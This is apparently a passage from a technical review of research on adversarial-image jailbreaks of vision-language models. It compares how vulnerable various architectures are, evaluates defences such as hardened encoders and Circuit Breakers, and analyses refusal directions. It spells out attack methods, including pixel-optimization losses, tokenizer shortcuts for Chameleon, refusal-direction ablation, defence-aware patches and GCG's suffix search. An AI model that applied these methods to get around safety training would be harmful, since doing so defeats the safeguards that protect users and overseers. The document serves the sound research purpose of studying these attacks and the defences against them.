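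Carlini and colleagues succeeded on all four models they attacked, so they could not rank the models by success rate. They also recorded the ℓ2 distance between each finished image and its random starting point.

| Model | How image information reaches the backbone | Mean ℓ2 distance | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | a single linear layer | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 0.6 levels |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction tuning | a small network that condenses the picture into 32 visual tokens | 2.51 ± 1.45 | 1.6 levels |
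| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | the same | 2.71 ± 2.12 | 1.8 levels |
| LLaMA Adapter | learned prompts inside the backbone's layers | 3.91 ± 0.36 | 2.6 levels |

(The last column assumes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.)

The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models and concludes that small design decisions can make an attack up to ten times easier. The means in its table show a smaller gap, with attacks on the other models needing about three to four and a half times the distance needed for LLaVA. The paper also reports little variation between prompts, but the figures for MiniGPT-4 vary a lot, and for its RLHF version the spread is nearly as large as the mean.

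These distances are larger than necessary for the attack to succeed. The attack lowered the loss with nothing to keep the image close to its starting point, and it stopped at the first success, so the distances partly reflect the path the optimizer took.

A rough calculation shows how the design could matter. If the image moves a short distance r in the best direction, the loss falls by about r · ‖g‖, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule,

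g = J_Eᵀ · J_Cᵀ · g_H

Here g_H is the gradient with respect to the visual tokens, and J_E and J_C are the derivative matrices of the encoder and the connector. A connector that magnifies small differences between the encoder's outputs makes g longer, so a smaller change to the image is enough. A connector that condenses the image into a few tokens may discard some of the directions an attacker could use.

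The experiment can't show which part was responsible because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 differ in both their encoders and connectors. Their training also differs, since LLaVA's developers trained its backbone on images while MiniGPT-4's developers froze theirs. Carlini and colleagues leave finding the cause to future research.

### Thirty models, one image each

Most early studies attacked the same few models, which differ from one another in many ways. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) instead used Prismatic, a suite of several dozen models built with the same training code. They added 18 new models by combining six backbones with three encoders, so they could change one component while keeping the others fixed.

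They optimized images on 30 of these models, one model at a time. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP (a similar network also trained on captioned pictures), and SigLIP combined with DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. The backbones included Vicuna, Llama 2 with and without chat training, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct and two sizes of Gemma Instruct.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized 512 by 512 pixel images for up to 50,000 steps, using three sets of harmful requests paired with target answers. In one set, AdvBench, each target only agrees to the request and restates it. The largest set had 48,000 training pairs on 51 topics, with full harmful answers as targets.

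The researchers tested the images on new requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0% to 100%. They had also tried two specialized safety classifiers but dropped them because the classifiers' results often differed from the researchers' own judgments.

Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps on the model used to optimize the image, whether or not the backbone had undergone instruction tuning or safety training. In one experiment, the attacked model scored about 87.5%, while closely related models scored about 15% with an unoptimized image. The 87.5% is an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, not a share of successful requests.

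Schaeffer and colleagues then optimized a single image against eight models at once, by adding up the models' losses:

L(x) = −Σ_m Σ_i log p_m(a_i | x, q_i)

where m runs over the eight models and i over the training requests. They did this for three different groups of eight. In each group the image jailbroke all eight models on new requests. It took about as many steps as an attack on a single model and reached about the same loss.

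They suggest that an image can be varied in too many ways. An image of this size has 786,432 values, and eight models may constrain only a small part of that space. If so, changes that help attack one model need not interfere much with changes that help attack another.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images had little or no effect on models left out of the optimization, even those that shared an encoder or backbone with an attacked model. They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, and strong transfer only when they attacked several near-copies of the target together.

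The white-box result is strong evidence that none of these encoders or backbones protects a model by itself, but the test could easily miss smaller differences in robustness, like the one Carlini and colleagues measured. The attack could set every pixel to any value, so a model that needed three times as large a change would still fail quickly.

### Training the connector first

LLaVA's developers trained the connector alone, then together with the backbone. Prismatic's developers found that a model performs equally well without the first stage. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a one-stage and a two-stage model that started with the same encoder, backbone and randomly initialized connector.

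An image optimized on the one-stage model did not work on the two-stage model, but images kept some of their effect when the second model differed only in having extra training data. The first stage of two-stage training changes only the connector, so Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image vectors enter the backbone largely determines which images work.

Neither recipe is safer against the direct attack, which jailbroke every model tested, including the two-stage one. Retraining the connector might make existing adversarial images useless, but anyone with the new weights could optimize a new one.

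### A hardened vision encoder

Developers can also train the encoder to resist adversarial changes. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a version of CLIP that they call Sim-CLIP+. For each training picture x, they ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make a perturbed copy x′. They then trained the encoder E to give both pictures similar vectors by minimizing

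L(E) = −cos(E(x), E(x′))

An encoder could minimize this loss by giving every picture the same vector, but it would then be useless. To prevent that, Hossain and Imteaj held one of the two vectors fixed while adjusting the other, then swapped their roles. The finished encoder replaces CLIP in an existing LLaVA model, and the rest of the model needs no retraining.

The test used 100 toxicity prompts and an image optimized on Qi and colleagues' derogatory corpus with a perturbation budget of 128/255. The table gives the share of responses that Perspective API flagged on at least one attribute. FARE is another adversarially trained version of CLIP.

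| Encoder | LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | LLaVA with Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62% | 65% |
| FARE | 36% | 47% |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 34% | 42% |

The drop is large, and the models answered questions about ordinary pictures slightly better with Sim-CLIP+ than with CLIP. But Hossain and Imteaj made the adversarial images on a surrogate model and don't describe any attack optimized against the hardened encoder, so their experiment tests whether the attack transfers to a new encoder. Since Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on other models even without a defence, replacing CLIP with almost any other encoder might have weakened the attack. A version of CLIP given the same amount of extra training on unperturbed pictures would be a useful control.

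The other defences in the study make this more plausible. On the LLaMA-2 model, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it, lowered the rate to 33–35%, about the same as Sim-CLIP+ and FARE. All three may simply have returned the model to its clean-image baseline, a figure Hossain and Imteaj don't report.

Some of the table's figures can't be right. For the LLaMA-2 model with ordinary CLIP and a budget of 16/255, it lists 48% of responses as having the attribute "toxicity", but only 43% as having at least one of six toxic attributes that include "toxicity".

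Hossain and Imteaj say the training works partly by obfuscating gradients, which means making them less useful to an attacker. This is a warning sign because an attacker can often approximate a gradient that is missing or misleading. They also trained the encoder on image changes of at most 4/255, but someone jailbreaking their own copy can make much larger changes or put the original CLIP encoder back. A hardened encoder is more promising for protecting an honest user's assistant, because the attacker can't alter the model and may need to keep the image changes small.

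### Backbones with different safety training

Qi and colleagues attacked two models built on Vicuna and one built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they considered the most thoroughly safety-trained open language model at the time. For each model, the table gives the toxicity rate under the most effective of the four perturbation limits they tried.

| Model | Backbone | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Increase | Increase as a share of non-toxic responses |
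|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | 34.8% | 67.2% | 32.4 points | 50% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna | 34.2% | 61.3% | 27.1 points | 41% |
| LLaVA | LLaMA-2-Chat | 9.2% | 52.3% | 43.1 points | 47% |

With an ordinary image, the LLaMA-2-Chat model gave toxic responses about a quarter as often as the others. Under attack, most of that advantage disappeared. The last column shows the increase in the share of toxic responses divided by the share that were not toxic before the attack. By this measure, the attack was about as effective on the LLaMA-2-Chat model, which had more safety training, as on the other two.

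This comparison doesn't isolate the backbone, because the LLaVA model also has a different encoder and connector. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, a LLaVA model required the smallest image changes of any model tested. LLaVA's design could therefore have cancelled some of the protection that LLaMA-2-Chat provided.

The studies disagree about whether Vicuna counts as safety-trained. Qi and colleagues treat it as an aligned model because it learned from ChatGPT's conversations to decline requests, while Schaeffer and colleagues list it among the backbones that lack safety training. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, only the LLaVA row tests whether an image can overcome safety training, and the rise from 9.2% to 52.3% is the more important result.

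Hossain and Imteaj compared two LLaVA models that share a CLIP encoder. Adversarial images made on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 34% of the time against the model with a Vicuna-7B backbone and 28% against the one with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They attribute the difference to RLHF, but they tested only 25 requests, so the gap is only one or two requests. The LLaMA-2 backbone is also nearly twice as large as the Vicuna one.

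### Why text-based safety training gives little protection

Carlini and colleagues' experiment offers a closer test of safety training because it included two versions of MiniGPT-4, one with instruction tuning and one with RLHF. The mean distance an attacker had to move the image was 2.51 for the instruction-tuned version and 2.71 for the RLHF version. This 8% difference is much smaller than the spread within either group, so RLHF did not measurably increase the change needed.

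Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that safety-trained backbones failed just as quickly agrees with this, but they point out a weakness in it. Fine-tuning a safety-trained language model, even on harmless text, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and so can the training that turns it into a vision-language model. Some of their "safety-trained" backbones may have lost much of the effect of their safety training before the attack began. This is less of a concern for MiniGPT-4, because its developers did not change the backbone's weights.

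A simple calculation suggests why safety training offers so little resistance. Suppose the target is a single token, and training cuts its probability from 10% to 0.01%. The model now writes the token a thousand times less often on ordinary inputs, but the attack does not become a thousand times harder. The attacker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which rises only from 2.3 to 9.2. In the earlier example with LLaVA-1.5's input size, one sign step was predicted to change the loss by 2.7, so about three more steps would make up the difference. Real attacks take longer because the prediction holds only for small changes to the image.

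Safety training also covers only some of the inputs a model can receive. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues list about ten families of open models, from BLIP to Qwen-VL-Chat, and mark none as having had safety training as a vision-language model. Experiments on these models use images to test refusals that were learned from text alone. Qi and colleagues warn policymakers against writing RLHF into regulation as a standard safeguard, because text-based training does not automatically protect a model that also accepts images.

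Chameleon's developers trained it on images and text together from the start, and also trained it for safety. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 2.5% of JailbreakBench requests and refused 77.5%. Rando and colleagues consider it too cautious because it also often refuses harmless requests. They still jailbroke it with images, but Circuit Breakers, an extra defence trained only on text, stopped nearly all of those attacks.

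### Early fusion and the missing gradient

In a LLaVA-style model, a slightly different picture produces slightly different visual tokens. Chameleon works differently. A separate network turns the picture into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, then replaces each vector with a token from a fixed vocabulary. In the usual form of this step, the vector zᵢ gets the token whose codebook vector c is nearest:

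kᵢ = argmin_j ‖zᵢ − c_j‖

The language model then looks up an embedding for the token kᵢ, just as it does for a word.

If the vectors had only one dimension and the codebook contained just 0 and 10, every value below 5 would become 0 and every value above 5 would become 10. A small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is for rounded pixel values. With rounding, the attacker can compute gradients as if the output equaled the input. That doesn't work here because the input is a vector of 256 numbers, while the language model receives an embedding of 4,096.

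Rando and colleagues trained small two-layer networks to stand in for the missing step, and called them tokenizer shortcuts. They used a public collection of pictures because Chameleon's own training data is secret. They tried two designs:

- The embedding shortcut maps each vector straight to an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Its training pushed this output towards the embedding of the token that Chameleon would have chosen.
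- The one-hot shortcut assigns a probability to each of 16,384 tokens. The model then receives the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

A shortcut lets the attacker compute a gradient from the answer back to the pixels and run the usual optimization loop. Rando and colleagues optimized an image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on the pixel changes and target texts that restated the request. They then tested each image twice, first with the shortcut in the model and then with Chameleon's normal tokenization.

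| | With the shortcut | With normal tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The second column matters more, because only those tests used Chameleon as its developers released it. Images made with the embedding shortcut never worked in those tests. The shortcut can output points in the embedding space that correspond to no token, and the optimization apparently came to rely on them. Restoring the normal tokenizer kept those points from reaching the model.

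The one-hot shortcut can only output mixtures of real token embeddings, so its output stays closer to the model's normal input. Even so, its images succeeded a third less often when Rando and colleagues removed the shortcut. But the 47.5% success rate represents 38 of 80 requests, compared with two without an attack, so discrete tokens did not make Chameleon safe.

### Choosing how sharply to pick a token

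The success of the one-hot shortcut depends heavily on a setting called the softmax temperature, T. The shortcut computes a score s_j for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(s_j / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

At low temperatures, nearly all the probability goes to one token. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by 6, the leading token gets 99.75% of the probability at T = 1, and a small change in its score hardly affects that share. At T = 6 it gets 73%, and the same change in score has about 13 times as much effect. A higher temperature therefore gives the attacker a stronger gradient, but it also makes the input a blend of tokens that the real tokenizer would never produce.

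| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 | T = 8 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| With normal tokenization | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

The results fit this tradeoff. At 1, the attack rarely works even with the shortcut. At 2 and 4, the images work about equally well with and without it, so the approximation is accurate enough, but the optimization is still weak. At 8 and above, most of the successes disappear when Chameleon processes the image normally, without the shortcut.

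The attack's success rate peaks sharply at a temperature of 6, which makes the 47.5% hard to interpret as a measure of Chameleon's robustness. An attacker who had tried only temperatures of 1 and 10 would have concluded that the unmodified model was immune. A better shortcut, or one whose temperature falls during optimization, might succeed more often. But Rando and colleagues chose the best of six settings, which could have inflated the figure a little.

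Early fusion therefore made the attack less reliable, at least in this first attempt. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial developers were moving towards early-fusion models, but Chameleon was then the only open family they could test. Many newer open models, including Qwen3-VL, still pass continuous vectors to the backbone, so an attacker can run the ordinary gradient attack on them without a tokenizer shortcut.

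### Newer open models

White-box results on newer models give no consistent ranking of which designs are most vulnerable. Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested four models and found that Phi-3.5-Vision gave the fewest unsafe answers (20.5%) when the image was optimized toward a single phrase, but the most (93.4%) when it was optimized toward several responses. This is a large reversal even allowing for the doubts about their judge, since the model's design and weights were the same in both cases.

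In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacks meant to make the same model misdescribe a picture nearly always failed, and the paper suggests studying the model's architecture to find out why. This robustness evidently does not extend to the model's refusals.

Cui and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about Qwen2.5-VL's vulnerability, because they made their UltraBreak image on the older Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL, which was trained separately, complied with 14.29% of the plain SafeBench requests and 60.32% under the attack. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 0% to 35.77%. Part of the increase may come from the attack's rewording of the requests rather than from the image. Optimizing the image directly on Qwen2.5-VL might raise the rates further.

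A team in the 2025 ATLAS Challenge reported even higher rates on two other open models. Its attack succeeded with 91.6% of 350 harmful prompts on Qwen-VL and 98.9% on InternVL-2, according to *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on the competition. The team had white-box access, but it also disguised the wording of the prompts. In separate tests, the disguise alone reached 64.6% and the optimization alone 72.8%. Without a rate for the plain prompts, these figures can't show how much either model's safety training reduced the attack's success.

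## What the adversarial image changes inside the model

An attacker can stop a model from refusing without knowing why it refuses, because the gradient finds pixels that work either way. To explain the effect, researchers examine the model's activations, the internal vectors that each layer of the backbone computes for each token. Three accounts are in circulation:

| Account | What the image does | What it predicts |
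|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | puts vectors into the backbone's input space that no text could produce | the attack fails if those vectors are replaced with ordinary ones |
| Refusal direction | pushes activations away from a direction associated with refusal | pushing them back restores refusals, and removing the direction jailbreaks the model without an image |
| Image shift | moves activations out of the range that safety training covered, as any image does | ordinary images also weaken refusals, and undoing their shift restores them |

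More than one of these accounts can be true. The soft-prompt account describes what enters the backbone, while the other two describe what happens in later layers, so an image could be a soft prompt that works by suppressing the refusal direction.

Much of the evidence is correlational. A model that is about to comply must have different activations from one that is about to refuse, because it is about to write different words. Finding such a difference therefore reveals little about its cause. Researchers can learn more by changing the activations directly and checking whether the answers change.

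### Vectors that no text could produce

Qi and colleagues motivated their attack by comparing it to prompt tuning, and the soft-prompt account comes from that comparison. The best support for the account is the image that made LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, because the image worked like a written instruction. But plain text could produce the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a jailbreak needs vectors that text can't produce.

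On Chameleon, images made with the embedding shortcut relied on vectors that matched no token, and none of them worked with the normal tokenizer. Many images made with the one-hot shortcut did work with it. A particular image can therefore depend on abnormal vectors, but a jailbreak doesn't require them.

The account also doesn't easily explain why an adversarial image jailbreaks the model when an ordinary photograph doesn't. Because of the modality gap, the vectors of photographs also lie far from those of text, so being outside the region that text occupies can't be enough to cause a jailbreak.

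### Computing and removing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024, in work on text-only models. To compute it, researchers run the model on a set H of harmful requests and a set S of harmless ones, record the activation h(x) at one layer near the end of each prompt, and subtract the averages:

r = (1/|H|) · Σ_{x∈H} h(x) − (1/|S|) · Σ_{x∈S} h(x)

Averaging over many requests cancels most of what is specific to each one, such as its topic, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. Each layer gives a different vector, and *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts.

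The usual way to remove the direction is to scale r to length 1, giving r̂, and subtract each activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) · r̂

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the averages are (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂. Removing this component changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of zero along r̂, so later layers can no longer use the original component in their computations.

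Rando and colleagues did this on Chameleon, with no image and no change to the requests:

| Requests used to find the direction | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Direction not removed | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 73.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 2.5% |

One request was not enough to find the direction, presumably because that request's own subject and wording dominate a single activation. With 20 requests, removing the direction jailbroke the model on more test requests than the best universal image did (81.3% against 72.5%), though the gap is only seven of 80 requests and could be chance. Rando and colleagues think images do worse because they can act only through the input.

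Removing the direction by hand is a strong intervention, and it shows that Chameleon's refusals depend on something close to a single direction. But the experiment didn't measure what adversarial images do to that direction, so it doesn't establish that they work by suppressing it. In a footnote, Rando and colleagues add that the method could not find a refusal direction at all from image inputs, which casts doubt on the assumption that the model handles harmful text and harmful images in the same way.

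Azulay and colleagues used text to find a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B, then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with it. In the late layers, alignment was strongest for harmful text and moderate for harmful images. It almost vanished under one of their visual attacks, which replaces the harmful content with something else. They interpret this as a sign that the attack suppresses refusal, but it could also mean that the model never recognized the request as harmful and so never triggered refusal. The result may not apply to gradient-optimized images, because the images in this study were not pixel-optimized and an optimized image normally comes with a request in plain words.

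### Circuit Breakers on Chameleon

Circuit Breakers is a defence that retrains a model so that the internal representations behind harmful output no longer lead to a usable answer. The training uses only text. If adversarial images put the model in a state quite unlike any that text produces, the defence should fail to stop them.

Rando and colleagues applied the defense to Chameleon and optimized new images on the defended model. They left the tokenizer shortcuts on during the test. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after. The universal images and the refusal direction each used 20 training requests.

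| | Original model | With Circuit Breakers | Refusals with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| One image per request, one-hot | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| One image per request, embedding | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| Universal image, one-hot | 51.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Universal image, embedding | 72.5% | 10.0% | 53.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 81.3% | 5.0% | 38.8% |

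The defence carried over from text to images. It still worked after Rando and colleagues removed the refusal direction, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to refuse.

That last result limits what Circuit Breakers can reveal about the image. The defence acts on the representations behind harmful output, which is text whether an image or a text prompt elicited it. The defence would therefore still block a harmful answer even if the image bypassed refusal through a mechanism that no text could trigger. The experiment suggests that image and text jailbreaks lead to similar representations, but provides little evidence about how the image produces them.

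The zeros also need careful interpretation, because about a third of the defended model's answers under attack were neither refusals nor harmful. Circuit Breakers often turned the output into gibberish full of special characters, which the judges sometimes scored as a jailbreak, so Rando and colleagues stopped counting answers with more than 15 special characters as successes. The rule is reasonable, but it could also exclude harmful answers that contain many symbols, such as computer code.

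The attack was the ordinary one, which optimizes the image to make the model begin its answer with an affirmative prefix. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a loss term that keeps the internal representations close to those of the undefended model. Rando and colleagues suggest combining output and activation targets in future work, but they did not try it.

### Optimizing an image to move the activations

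Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, tested directly whether pixels can push activations in a chosen direction. They started from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, and looked for an image that would have the same effect. With v_l for the steering vector at layer l, x₀ for a grey or random starting image and λ_l for the weight given to each layer, they minimized

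L(x) = Σ_q Σ_l λ_l · ‖h_l(x, q) − [h_l(x₀, q) + v_l]‖²

summed over the last few token positions as well. No target text appears in this loss. The image only has to reproduce the activations that the steering vector would have caused, and one image has to do so for many prompts.

Each test question had two prepared answers, one that refuses and one that complies. The refusal score is the refusing answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, averaged over the questions and multiplied by 100.

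| | Unsteered | Steering vector against refusal | Image against refusal | Steering vector for refusal | Image for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 33.4 | 41.7 | 93.4 | 83.1 |
| Idefics2 | 52.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 | 81.7 | 94.0 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the image achieved about three quarters of the steering vector's reduction, and on Idefics2 it achieved a larger reduction than the vector. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the images did not work simply by making the models less capable. A follow-up, *VISOR++* (2025), produced one image that imitates the steering vectors of two models, but the image transferred weakly to other models.

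This is good evidence that an image can control refusal through the activations. But a lower score only shows that the model ranks one prepared answer above another, not that it would write harmful instructions. Xu and colleagues' JPA attack provides more direct evidence. It optimized the image against a predictor that reads the model's activations, and the model's own answers became unsafe more often. In both cases, the researchers optimized the image specifically to change the activations. An image optimized to produce "Sure, here is" might change them in the same way, or it might work differently.

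### Ordinary images also move the activations

The image-shift account predicts that even an image with no adversarial pattern and no information can make a jailbreak more likely, and this holds on older models. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, report that adding a blank image to harmful requests raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's jailbreak rate by 28.13%, presumably meaning percentage points.

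Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured how adding an image to a request shifts the activations of five models, at three layers each. They subtracted the activation for the request alone from the activation for the same request with an image. At the middle layer they tested in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts for harmless images and for jailbreak images pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.949. The similarity was at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer.

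They then subtracted the harmless-image direction from the activations while the model processed jailbreak images. At that layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate rose from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 15.9%, so the increase didn't come from disturbing the model in general. The harmless-image direction produced a higher refusal rate than the random one in 13 of the 15 combinations.

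These refusal rates come from a keyword list applied to the start of the answer. When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, the measured refusal rate with the jailbreak images was already 81% to 95%, and the average gain shrank from 41 percentage points to 8. This looks more serious than the change of scale they describe, because it implies that most of the supposed jailbreaks were refusals or deflections that the keyword list missed. The direction affects how answers begin much more than whether the model complies.

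Yin and colleagues propose that some images jailbreak a model because they push further than others along the shared direction. Their own measurements give this limited support. Position along that direction separated jailbreak images from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.66, not far above guessing. A classifier that used the whole activation reached about 0.99 and did just as well after they removed the shared direction, so nearly all the information that distinguishes the two kinds of image remains without it.

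The image shift also overlaps with the refusal direction. Yin and colleagues compared it with a direction computed from text-only requests, with both oriented from refusal towards compliance. The cosine was positive in all 15 combinations and averaged 0.35. That is far higher than expected by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it accounts for only about 12% of the shift's squared length, so most of the image's effect on the activations lies outside the refusal direction.

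The study's jailbreak images came from four benchmarks, made up mostly of pictures with written words or generated scenes. It reports no separate result for pixel-optimized images.

### The jailbreak-related shift

Wei and colleagues isolated the part of the shift that matters for jailbreaks. They took harmful requests paired with images and sorted them by outcome, into those that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered and those that it refused. With μ_jail and μ_ref for the average activations of the two groups, the jailbreak direction is

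d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

and the jailbreak-related shift of an image x with request q is

s(x, q) = [h(x, q) − h(q)] · d

where h(q) is the activation for the request alone. The usual refusal direction compares harmful requests with harmless ones. This one compares two outcomes for harmful requests, so it should capture the decision to refuse and leave out the recognition of harm. Wei and colleagues argue that the two come apart in a jailbreak. The activations of jailbroken requests stayed distinct from those of harmless ones, and many of the harmful answers included a warning that the activity was illegal or dangerous.

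As a share of the total shift, s was typically above 0.3 when an image jailbroke the model and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. This correlation is partly built in, since d was defined by the outcome. The interventions are more convincing. Subtracting the component s · d cut the success rate on the HADES benchmark from 84.9% to 12.4%, while an equal change in a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding a typical amount of d to requests that the model had refused turned 79.9% of them into jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a random direction.

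Directions computed from one category of harm, such as fraud or violence, worked nearly as well on the other four. This supports the idea that universal images exploit a shared refusal mechanism, although these interventions used generated pictures and pictures of words, not adversarially optimized images.

Wei and colleagues included one set of images optimized with LLaVA-1.5-7B's gradients to elicit agreement. As with the other images, the shift was larger when the model complied than when it refused, and removing the shift cut their success rate from 76.1% to 11.3%. But each optimized image was joined to a generated picture and a picture of the harmful words, and those two parts alone had succeeded 84.9% of the time. The optimized pixels may have contributed nothing, so it is hard to attribute the shift to them.

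Newer models seem much less affected by images of this kind. The same combination of a generated picture and written words succeeded on 14.9% of the HADES requests with Qwen2-VL, 11.1% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% with Qwen3-VL-8B. If merely adding an image no longer moves these models outside the range of their safety training, the image-shift account can't explain why optimized images would work on them.

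### An attack that anticipates the defence

Wei and colleagues also use subtraction of the jailbreak-related shift as a defence, which they call JRS-Rem. It acts only when s makes up more than 0.2 of the total shift. An attacker who knows this can look for an image that jailbreaks the model while keeping s below the threshold. Yin and colleagues report the same weakness in the defences they tested and leave it to future work.

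Wei and colleagues tried such an attack. They optimized a universal patch covering the top quarter of the picture for 3,000 steps, with the defence switched on. The loss rewarded ten affirmative prefixes and penalized any layer where the share rose above 0.18:

L(x) = L_prefix(x) + λ · mean_l max(0, s̃_l(x) − 0.18)

Here s̃_l is the share at layer l, and λ is the penalty's weight. On 100 HADES requests, the attack succeeded 14% of the time with λ = 0.1, 6% with λ = 1 and 12% with λ = 10. A patch optimized without regard to the defence succeeded 12% of the time with the defence on and 79% with it off.

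Wei and colleagues conclude that knowing about the defence gives an attacker little advantage, but the baselines cast doubt on this. They again placed the patch on generated scenes containing written words. On the full benchmark, such scenes succeeded without a patch 84.9% of the time against the undefended model and 12.4% against the defended one. So the patch didn't raise the success rate even against the undefended model, and its failure against the defended one is weak evidence that the defence is robust. A harder test would let the attacker change the whole picture, and would start from requests that the undefended model refuses when shown an ordinary photograph.

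## Optimized images compared with optimized text suffixes

An attacker who has a model's weights can optimize the wording of a prompt instead of an image. If optimized text works as well as optimized images, adding vision to a language model gives the attacker little new. Images were more effective in most direct tests, but how much more depends on the task, the text method and, for Chameleon, whether the tokenizer shortcut was left on.

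### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Before turning to images, Carlini and colleagues attacked text with two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, which search for tokens that make a language model write a chosen phrase. The attacker could insert 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The target was a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

| | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after it |
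|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, no safety training | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna's low rates could mean that its training made it robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have worked. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they knew a working input existed. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always writes "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it write a closing bracket instead. They kept the cases in which a continuation came up about once in a million sequences, then tested whether the two attacks could make GPT-2 produce that continuation.

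The text attacks ARCA and GBDA solved 11.1% and 3.1% of the puzzles, each of which had a known solution. When allowed ten times as many tokens as that solution needed, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. A failed text attack was therefore poor evidence that a model was robust. However, the puzzles used GPT-2 and harmless words, so the results didn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable to text attacks.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might get harmful output from a safety-trained model. They argued this partly from adversarial images, which had already shown that some input vectors produce such output. This doesn't show that text can do the same, because text can reach only the vectors in the model's vocabulary, and the vectors from an adversarial image may be far from all of those. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text attack published weeks later by a team that included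 Carlini and one of his co-authors, supported the conjecture.

### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. It adds a suffix s, usually 20 tokens long, to a request q and minimizes

L(s) = −log p(a | q, s)

where a is an affirmative prefix that restates the request. The restatement matters in text. If the target were only "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which would also make "Sure" likely.

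A pixel value can move from 100 to 101, but a token can only be swapped for a different token, whose embedding may be a long way off. GCG uses the gradient to suggest swaps and then tests them. Each step goes as follows:

1. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding hᵢ at each position i in the suffix.
2. For every token v in the vocabulary, the attacker predicts how the loss would change if v replaced the current token sᵢ: Δᵢ(v) = [e(v) − e(sᵢ)] · ∂L/∂hᵢ, where e(v) is the embedding of v.
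3. The attacker keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible swaps.
4. The attacker picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each resulting suffix to get its true loss.
5. The suffix with the lowest true loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

The fourth step is necessary because the prediction assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one embedding to the other. Over such a distance it often doesn't, as in this invented example:

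| Swap | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | −1.9 | +0.4 |
| Second candidate | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Third candidate | −1.1 | −0.8 |

An attacker who trusted the gradient would make the first swap, and the loss would rise. GCG would make the third.

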